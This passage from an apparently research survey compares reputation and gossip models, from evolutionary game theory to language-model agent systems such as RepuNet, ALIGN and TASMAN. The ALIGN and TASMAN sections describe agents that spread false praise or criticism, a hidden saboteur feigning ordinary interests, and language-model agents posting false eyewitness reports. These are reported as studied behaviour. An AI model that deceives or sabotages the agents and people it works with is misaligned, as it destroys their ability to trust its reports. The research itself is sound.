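Cooperation was harder to sustain with private scores, especially in larger groups, where each player saw a smaller share of the meetings. With about ten onlookers per meeting, players willing to help newcomers made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

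Neither version can represent the friend's complaint or the rumour the buyer doesn't believe, because the players never talk. Sabater and colleagues object that evolutionary game theorists ignored the difference between image and reputation, and so also ignored the decision to pass on an evaluation one may not agree with. They think this led the theorists to underestimate how much talk can warn people about cheats.

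Nowak and Sigmund had already defended their approach by arguing that understanding the basic mechanisms requires "drastically simplified models". This is a good reply for their question, because whether helping benefits the helper depends on how often a refusal later leads to the refuser being denied help, and *q* measures this however the knowledge spreads. A rumour affects payoffs only if donors act on it. But the model takes *q* as given and assumes that what players know is correct. If they learn scores by talking, *q* depends on whether they have reason to talk and to be honest, and the model cannot determine whether it would exceed *c*/*b*.

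The model also contains little that resembles trust. Helping lowers a donor's payoff by the same amount whatever the recipient does next, so the donor is not vulnerable to the recipient's actions. The threshold *k* sets how deserving a recipient must be, whereas Marsh's similar-looking cooperation threshold concerns whether to rely on someone. If donors depend on anyone, they depend on the onlookers, who may later reward them.

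### When observers disagree

Even when everyone sees every interaction, image scoring takes a point from a player who refuses to help a habitual defector, just as it does from one who refuses to help a generous player. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later studies showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to help by mistake. Theorists therefore proposed rules, which they call social norms, that also take the recipient's standing into account. The table shows how an observer judges a donor under four of them.

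| What the donor does | Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Simple Standing and Stern Judging belong to the "leading eight" norms, which Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found could sustain cooperation despite errors. They assumed public assessment, in which everyone has the same opinion of each player. Under private assessment, observers judge for themselves, and one mistake can lead to others.

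Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, illustrate this with three people, here called Ann, Ben and Carla, who all start with good opinions of one another. Ben helps Ann, but Carla misjudges his action and decides he is bad. Carla later refuses to help Ben, which she considers justified. Ann and Ben still think Ben is good, so they see Carla's refusal as an unprovoked defection and now consider her bad. If Ann then refuses to help Carla, anyone who still thinks well of Carla will think badly of Ann.

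Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when observers make such errors. Even when one does evolve, frequent errors can reduce cooperation considerably.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki then worked out mathematically which norms are evolutionarily stable. A norm is evolutionarily stable if a small group using any other norm cannot spread in a population that uses it. They compared all 16 norms that judge a donor by the donor's action and the recipient's standing. In their model, everyone observes every meeting, but each observer independently misjudges the donor with probability *e*.

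With 10% of judgements wrong, Simple Standing was stable when the benefit of helping was 3 times the cost, but not when it was 1.1 times or less, or 20 times or more. At the high end, players who think well of everyone can invade, probably because refusing to help saves Simple Standing players little and may offend observers who like the recipient. When errors are rare, Simple Standing players help with a probability of about 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of judgements that are wrong, so they help 98% of the time if 1% of judgements are wrong. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range, and its users would hardly ever help at such low error rates.

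Under private assessment, Stern Judging is unstable whatever the benefit of cooperation and however rare the errors. If a donor follows the rule but an observer disagrees with the donor about the recipient, the observer judges the donor to be bad. Eventually every player, including defectors, looks good to half the population. Under Simple Standing, an observer approves of anyone who helps, whatever the observer thinks of the recipient, so many disagreements about recipients do not spread to opinions of donors.

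In simulations, Hilbe and colleagues had found that Simple Standing fails too. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference in results to the tests. They asked whether an established norm can resist rare invaders, while Hilbe and colleagues studied how likely a strategy is to take over a population when luck also affects the outcome. A norm could pass the first test and still seldom become established.

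By this stage, researchers use "image" and "reputation" almost interchangeably. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki record who thinks well of whom in a table called the "image matrix" and call its entries reputations. Each entry is one observer's own opinion, which is an image under both distinctions.

### How much gossip restores agreement

Theorists who assume that everyone agrees about reputations often justify the assumption by saying that people gossip. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip such agreement requires. Their population contains players who always help, players who never help and discriminators. After privately observing and judging one another, the players gossip in rounds. In each round, every player picks a random peer for each member of the population and adopts that peer's opinion of that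 member. Then the cycle repeats.

Let *τ* be the number of gossip rounds divided by the population size. A period of gossip multiplies disagreement by *e*^(−*τ*), where *e* is now the constant, about 2.718. In a population of 100, 40 rounds give a *τ* of 0.4 and remove about a third of the disagreement.

Kawakatsu and colleagues concentrate on Stern Judging, which fails without gossip. Let *B* be the benefit divided by the cost, *u* the chance that an observer misjudges and *v* the chance that a player who means to help fails to. A population of discriminators can resist invasion only if *B* exceeds *B*₀ = 1/((1 − 2*u*)(1 − *v*)) and *τ* exceeds

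ln[(2 − *B*/(*B* − 1/(2(1 − *u*)))) × *B*/(*B* − *B*₀)].

With both error rates at 2%, the minimum *τ* is 0.12 if help is worth five times its cost and 0.34 if it is worth twice its cost. For 100 people, that is 12 and 34 rounds of gossip between observations, respectively. The next table shows results calculated from their equations for discriminators when help is worth five times its cost.

| *τ* | Chance that two people agree about a third | Share of meetings in which the donor helps | Can defectors invade? |
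|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 72% | 69% | No |
| Unlimited | 100% | 94% | No |

Even when discriminators can resist defectors, they do not always take over. With a *τ* of 0.4, a population that starts with too few discriminators ends up with only defectors.

In this model, gossip sustains cooperation because listeners give up their own opinions and adopt the speaker's. Sabater and colleagues warned that agents that do this would lose their autonomy. But if listeners stored the gossip separately and kept acting on their own opinions, they would disagree as much as before.

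Keeping track of what others believe can support cooperation as well as gossip does, without anyone giving up their own opinion. In a second version of the model, each player consults one shared source with probability *Q* instead of asking random peers. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent when *τ* = −ln(1 − *Q*²). They also point out that *Q*² plays the same role as the probability, in earlier work on empathy, that an observer judges a donor from the donor's point of view. Such an observer may think that Ben is good but know that Carla thinks he is bad, and so excuse her refusal to help him. The observer needs a meta-belief about an opinion it does not share. The minimum *τ* of 0.12 corresponds to taking the donor's view in about 11% of judgements.

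Errors in gossip usually make cooperation harder to sustain. If listeners sometimes mistake a verdict for its opposite, more gossip is necessary, and for some benefits and costs of cooperating no amount is enough. But errors that mostly turn bad verdicts into good ones can reduce the amount of gossip necessary. When errors are frequent, a strong bias towards bad verdicts also helps, because people who keep hearing the same verdict soon agree.

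Michele Gelfand and colleagues reached a different result with another model, in which cooperation thrived only when gossip was accurate (Stanford University, 2024). They argue that gossip deters selfishness because people do not want to be gossiped about, and that this deterrent would be weak if generous people were spoken of as badly as selfish ones. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, by contrast, players observe one another afresh after every period of gossip, which limits how long a false judgement can last.

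### Gossip among reinforcement learners

The players in these models follow fixed strategies that spread by selection or imitation. Reinforcement learning agents instead learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) divides earlier work on reputation among such agents into two main groups, systems that give each agent one public label and systems that keep every assessment private. LR2, which Tianyu Ren and colleagues presented in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is in the second group, and its agents learn for themselves how to assess their neighbours. COOPER, a 2026 system by Xinwei Song and colleagues, lets agents exchange assessments over a fixed network in two-player games.

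Wu varied how far opinions travel among larger groups whose contacts keep changing. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1. Good behaviour that the agent sees moves its opinion towards 1, and bad behaviour moves it towards −1. Each agent then replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a certain distance. There is no gossip when that distance is zero, and every agent hears every other when it is unlimited.

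Wu reserves "reputation" for another number. At each step when someone observes an agent behaving well or badly, the system averages the whole population's opinions of that agent. The agent's reputation is the mean of the most recent averages, and the system adds it to the agent's reward.

One experiment used a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents, regrouped at random into tables of five before each of 1,000 rounds. In each pair at a table, two cooperators got 2 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while its victim got 0. Agents without reputations learnt to defect, while agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether gossip carried their opinions a distance of 5, a distance of 10 or to everyone. Wu suggests that gossip added little because agents soon met most of the others anyway, but reports no run of this game with reputation and without gossip.

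The reputation reward may explain most of the cooperation. If everyone else cooperates, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 from the game and eventually 1 from its reputation, while an agent that always defects gets 3 from the game but eventually loses 1 through its reputation. Cooperating therefore earns 3 in total and defecting earns 2, even if no one ever treats a defector differently. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, by contrast, a bad score harms an agent only because others refuse to help it. To test whether Wu's agents had learnt indirect reciprocity, one could remove the reputation reward but let them see their opinions of one another.

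Gossip mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, and agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Observers disapproved of agents that took one of the last two apples in view or fired at a target in good standing. Agents stripped the grid and ended with about 50 apples each when there was no reputation, but collected more than 110 each when there was, even without gossip.

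Wider gossip raised the harvest further, and agents spread their collecting over more of the game. They also aimed the beam more accurately at agents with negative reputations. However, the apples were shared less equally when opinions reached everyone. Wu's explanation is that a disgraced agent could then find no place where its reputation was unknown, so it may have been removed repeatedly before it could recover. Gossip within a distance of 5 kept most of the benefits without this loss of equality.

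In the condition without gossip, agents did not hear one another's opinions, but each agent's reward still included the whole population's average opinion of it. The rule about the beam also used the target's population-wide reputation. The experiments therefore compare ways of spreading opinions among agents already affected by a central score.

Without gossip, an opinion in Wu's system is an image by both content and source. Once agents average their opinions, an opinion is still an image by content, but by source it is a mixture of image and reputation. For example, if the buyer's opinion of the seller is 0.6, its friend's is −0.8 and no one else is near, both hold an opinion of −0.1 after one exchange. With unlimited gossip, every agent's opinion of the seller equals the latest entry in the seller's reputation, so the difference between image and reputation almost disappears.

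In Wu's model, reputation is an average of opinions, which Sabater and colleagues would consider closer to a shared evaluation than to a reputation. The closest thing to a meta-belief is what agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma learn about their own reputations, which tells them what others think of them. Agents cannot record a rumour without believing it. Wu also assumes that all agents report their opinions truthfully, and leaves strategic gossip, such as false reports about competitors, to future work.

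## Language-model agents: reputations built by gossip and trust scores that go unused

Unlike Wu's learning agents, which could pass on only numbers, agents built on language models can tell each other in sentences whether they saw a seller cheat, suspect the seller of cheating or have only heard a rumour. Their designers still have to decide what an agent stores after hearing such a sentence, and whether to tell the agent how to use that information.

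### RepuNet: one record for encounters and gossip

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system designed to stop language-model agents from exploiting one another. Its 20 agents all run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts describe ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. After each encounter, an agent writes assessments of its partner and itself, then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. It may also gossip about the partner to a third agent. The listener then updates its own assessment of that partner and may drop it as a contact, but gossip alone cannot create a new contact.

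Ren and colleagues call each verdict a reputation. It consists of a short description and a rating. The prompts specify the same five-weight form for the rating that Repage uses for its evaluations.

The agents played three games. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got 0. In the second, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the community. In the third, an investor handed money to a trustee, the amount doubled, and the trustee either divided it as agreed or kept more. The table gives the share of cooperative choices over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

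| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents had reputations. One possible reason is that it contained few warnings. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was praise, whereas Conte and Paolucci had advised agents to pass on bad news even when unsure of it. (Ren and colleagues also write that cooperation fell below 20% without reputations, but by their own figures this happened only when they removed gossip as well.)

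Reputations made a large difference, but this may not be because agents avoided bad partners. The prompts ask each agent to rate its own honesty, competence and willingness to help after every encounter, which might make a self-interested agent more helpful even if no one avoided it. Ren and colleagues removed agents' assessments of themselves and of others together, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

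They define an agent's reputation of itself as its perception of how others evaluate it, which would be a meta-belief. But to update this reputation, the agent is prompted to judge its own performance from its character description and its memory of the encounter, rather than to estimate what others think of it.

After an update, an agent cannot reliably tell its own experience from hearsay. An encounter and a piece of gossip both revise the same verdict, which has no field for the source of the information. Suppose the buyer from the earlier sections has had five good orders and then hears its friend's complaint. The new description might keep the two sources apart ("delivers well to me, though a friend reports being cheated") or merge them ("somewhat unreliable"). The prompt requires only a brief description, so whether the sources stay separate depends on the model's wording.

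RepuNet also keeps a separate memory of gossip, which records the speaker, the content and a credibility rating on a five-point scale. The rating depends on the speaker's standing and on how much earlier gossip the listener found hard to believe. An agent could therefore remember a rumour that it considers "very uncredible", much like the rumour in the buyer's log. But when the agent decides whether to keep a contact, the prompt gives it the merged verdict and its memory of the encounter or gossip that led to the decision. The prompts also treat gossip as the speaker's own viewpoint, so if Ann says "people say the seller cheats", the listener may well record that Ann thinks the seller cheats.

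### ALIGN: open-ended messages instead of scores

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, point out that RepuNet includes altruistic agents from the start. In their system, ALIGN, they instruct every agent to care only about its own long-term payoff. Unlike Wu's agents, ALIGN's agents benefit from a good reputation only through what others do for them.

The main test is the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5. Nine agents take turns as donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice, so nobody can return a favour directly. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. It then chooses a tone (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message about the donor, which stays in a log that every agent can read. Before acting, an agent receives this log and its own history in separate parts of the prompt, and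 ALIGN never combines them into a score.

Zhu and colleagues first work out when such messages could sustain cooperation. Suppose recipients report truthfully and donors refuse anyone who has ever refused. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit and *γ* the value an agent places on a payoff one turn later, relative to the same payoff now. An agent that always helps can then expect

−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*)/(1 − *γ*²),

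while one that refuses gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile if *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, or 0.2 in this game. Nowak and Sigmund's condition has the same ratio, but with the chance of knowing a score in place of patience.

The proof also exposes a weakness: the recipient gains nothing by telling the truth, because its message affects only how others treat the donor. It also gains nothing by lying, which is all Zhu and colleagues need for their result.

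In the experiments, *γ* was 0.99. Every game stopped after 36 rounds, but for the first two columns of the table, agents were told in their prompts that play would continue indefinitely. If agents know when the game will end, refusing is best in the last round, and by working backwards they can conclude that it is best in every round.

| Share of donors who helped | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end |
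|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The reasoning models rarely cooperated unless it could benefit them, which suggests that their future reputations affected their choices. GPT-4o mini cooperated nearly as often when it had nothing to gain, so its high cooperation rates are poor evidence that reputation affected its choices. RepuNet's main results also come from GPT-4o mini.

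The messages mix facts with opinions. In one example, an agent called Luke complains publicly of "Max's repeated defection, including in this round". No pair meets twice, so Luke saw Max refuse only once and must have based "repeated" on what other agents had written, but Luke states it as fact and gives no source. A reader who treats Luke's message and the earlier ones as separate evidence counts some of Max's refusals twice.

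Some messages are false. After Jack refused to help, a recipient running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite announced, "Jack cooperated this round!" In another game, Jack did help, but a recipient running on Qwen3 reported that he had refused and advised others not to help him. Both messages read like eyewitness reports, so a reader cannot tell from their wording that they are false.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which uses "trust" mainly for a score on messages, argues that language-model agents treat every incoming message alike. ALIGN's agents were more selective. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism, and agents on most models still earned more than the attackers. They report that capable agents checked messages against their own experience. The rules limit this check, because a donor has never dealt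 with the recipient it is about to judge. But the donor may have dealt with the agents who criticised that recipient, and it can compare what they wrote about the donor with what it actually did.

An ALIGN agent can thus treat a message as a claim by a named witness, which it may doubt. But witnesses are asked to assess what they have just seen, and they have no way to mark something as talk they don't endorse. The agents therefore mostly exchange what Conte and Paolucci call images.

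When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which digit meant good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

ALIGN's simulated market is closer to the buyer's problem. Buyers choose between customised and standardised goods without knowing their quality. A customised order is worth 3 to the buyer if the quality is high and 0 if it is low, while a standardised one is worth 2 if the quality is high and 1 if it is low. If *p* is the chance of high quality, the customised order is better on average when 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.5. Buyers who choose it are therefore relying on the seller to provide high quality. Among agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, public reviews raised the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%, and the share of high-quality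 goods from 11% to 99%.

### TASMAN: five negotiators and a hidden saboteur

Zhu and colleagues told their agents to consult the messages before acting. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use their evaluations well without such guidance. In their system, TASMAN, five parties negotiate over public projects. In one game, a delivery company, a transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board discuss permits for small freight depots.

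A deal settles five issues with four options each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible packages. Each party privately scores every package out of 100 and receives a fixed payoff if the talks fail. The parties take turns proposing a package for up to 15 rounds, and the first package that four parties accept, counting the proposer, becomes final.

One party is a saboteur that secretly wants no deal but must appear to have ordinary interests. The four honest parties can outvote it only if they are unanimous, because one honest rejection plus the saboteur's defeats a proposal. In every game, between seven and ten packages are good enough for all four.

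The same parties play 20 games in a row. Between games, the negotiating agents lose the transcripts and keep only a private number from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5, for each of the others. Sarker and colleagues call this number trust and tell the agents that a high value means a party "has negotiated reliably and in good faith". The researchers compare three ways of updating the number after each game.

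In the first, the language model reads the transcript and counts good and bad observations, such as commitments kept or broken, and a program applies the formula from Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system. Each game adds one unit of evidence in total, so a bad observation that is the only one in its game counts as much as ten in a game where all ten are bad. Older evidence shrinks by a tenth per game. Suppose a party keeps three commitments in the first game and breaks one. The program records 0.75 good and 0.25 bad, and trust is 1.75/3 = 0.58. If the only observation in the next game is a broken commitment, trust falls to (0.675 + 1)/(0.675 + 1.225 + 2) = 0.43.

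In the second method, the model scores a party using a rubric of five measures: how often it cast a decisive rejection, how much support its proposals won, how often it rejected what most others accepted, how often its own proposals narrowly failed, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The model chooses the weights and combines the measures into an obstruction score. New trust is then 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × (1 − obstruction). In the third, free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria and rates the party's conduct from 0 to 1, and this rating replaces (1 − obstruction) in the formula.

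### Finding the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues tested six model configurations but concentrated on two, the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in about 95% of games without any trust scores, which left little to improve. The non-reasoning models often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

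An honest agent counts as having identified the saboteur if it trusts the saboteur less than it trusts any of the three other honest parties. Random trust scores would meet this criterion a quarter of the time. When two of the honest parties were hard bargainers, agents identified the saboteur in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game, whichever method they used.

Across all 20 games, the best method depended on the model. Gemini identified the saboteur most often with its own criteria (about 98% of assessments) and least often with the rubric (74 to 77%), while Grok did best with the rubric (96 to 97%) and worst with its own criteria (75 to 89%). The beta formula identified the saboteur in 90 to 95% of assessments with both models.

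With the beta formula, honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. The saboteur's score was therefore closer to a stranger's than to that of a known bad actor, and it stood out only in comparison with the others. An agent that met the saboteur alone and saw a score of 0.45 would have little reason to worry.

Free-form scores also depended on what the assessor took trustworthiness to mean. With guidance, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while its more flexible agents gave it 0.31. Sarker and colleagues suggest that hard bargainers often read steady rejection as a sign of reliability, whereas the others read it as unwillingness to cooperate. A saboteur that always votes no is very predictable, so if trust is an estimate of what someone will do, both groups could make the same estimate and still disagree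 about the score.

### The trust-agreement gap

The next table shows how often the parties reached a deal. Some agents saw only their trust scores, while others also received guidance on using them. Voters were told that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best available, and that waiting for a distrusted blocker to change its mind may not be worthwhile. Proposers were told to give up on a vote they could not win and satisfy everyone else. Where a cell has three figures, they are for the beta formula, the rubric and free-form scoring, in that order.

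| Agreement rate (%) | No scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 53.0 / 48.5 / 47.0 | 50.5 / 45.0 / 47.0 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 45.0 / 43.0 / 48.5 | 46.0 / 42.5 / 52.5 |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 45.5 / 41.0 / 46.5 | 50.5 / 52.0 / 53.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5 / 37.0 / 45.0 | 68.5 / 58.0 / 68.5 |

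Scores alone never produced a statistically clear improvement, although Gemini's agreement rates with one hard bargainer rose by 6.5 to 12 percentage points. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 points. Guidance alone does not explain this rise, because when Sarker and colleagues gave Grok the same guidance with random scores, it reached agreement in 55.5% of games with one hard bargainer, 13 points less than with its own free-form scores.

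Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the agreement that a model loses by not using its scores as well as it could. Let *α*(*I*) be the chance of a deal when the agents receive instruction *I* on how to use their scores. The gap is

max over *I*′ of *α*(*I*′) − *α*(*I*),

with the same model and the same trust scores in both terms. (Strictly, the first term is the least upper bound, since there may be no single best instruction.) Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that does better gives a minimum size for the gap.

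They found such a minimum for Grok by giving guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0% for the beta scores, from 37.0% to 65.0% for the rubric scores and from 45.0% to 61.5% for the free-form scores. The gap for the beta scores is therefore at least 30.5 points, or 47% of the failed games. However, about ten of those points only bring agreement back to the level that agents reached with no scores. With two hard bargainers, agreement rose by between 3.5 and 8 points, which could be due to chance.

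Many of the failed games came close to a deal. In games with two hard bargainers and trust scores, about 90% of Gemini's failures and up to 48% of Grok's included an honest proposal that all the honest parties could have accepted, but that one hard bargainer rejected along with the saboteur. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur. If the saboteur was sure to vote no, the bargainer's own vote would decide the outcome, but the bargainer recognised this in its written reasoning in only 0.8% of cases. Some agents instead concluded that the deal would fail however they voted.

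The instructions may also have caused some of this behaviour. Sarker and colleagues told hard bargainers to reject, by default, any deal that barely cleared their minimum. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or overrode their trust scores in 74 to 94% of these decisive rejections, sometimes citing their role. Such an agent may know whom to trust but give its role more weight. The gap includes these cases as unused trust, along with cases where an agent fails to see that its vote is decisive.

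### What TASMAN's trust scores measure

A TASMAN trust score comes from a formula with "reputation" in its name, but it is an image by content because it records whether a party negotiates in good faith, not what anyone says about that party. It is also an image by source, if experience includes watching how someone treats others, because each agent computes its scores from games it played in and the agents never exchange scores. The transcripts contain public remarks, so one party's complaint about another could affect a third party's score, but TASMAN has no channel for reports about earlier games.

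In Staab and Muller's terms, the gap is between a trust belief and a trust act. It arises because a language-model agent reads the score and then chooses how to act on it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives that choice to software instead. Several agents answer the same question and debate it, and the software combines their answers, weighting each by the agent's reputation. "Reputation" here means a record of the quality of an agent's past answers and of any suspicious behaviour. The software also checks the current answer, because an agent could earn a good record and then exploit it. On the MATH set of competition problems, accuracy was 66.75% without attackers and 61.95% with them, compared with 59.25% and 54.37% for the best alternatives. The record is the system's own image of each agent, and the agents need not be told that it exists.

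TASMAN reveals little about the third part of Staab and Muller's division, the willingness to depend on someone. A voter knows exactly what a deal is worth to it, and the proposer cannot break the deal once it passes. Accepting therefore does not leave the voter vulnerable to the proposer the way prepayment leaves a buyer vulnerable to a seller.

Rejecting a deal is often riskier than accepting it. Suppose a deal is worth 77 to a hard bargainer, failure is worth 62, and the bargainer hopes for a later deal worth 92. If *p* is the chance of getting that later deal, holding out is better on average only if 62 + 30*p* > 77, or *p* > 0.5. A high trust score for the proposer can lower the bargainer's estimate of *p*, because it suggests that the others are honest about having little more to give. The bargainer then relies on that honesty to some extent, since a false claim could make it settle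 for too little. But a bargainer that trusted nobody and disliked risk would also accept the 77.

A high acceptance rate can therefore come from trust or from caution, and Sarker and colleagues did not vary the possible losses separately from the trust scores. To measure willingness to risk a loss, they would need deals that a party could break after the vote, and the amount the others would then lose would have to vary from small to large. If agents with the same trust scores accepted the small risks and refused the large ones, the difference would reflect how much they were willing to lose.
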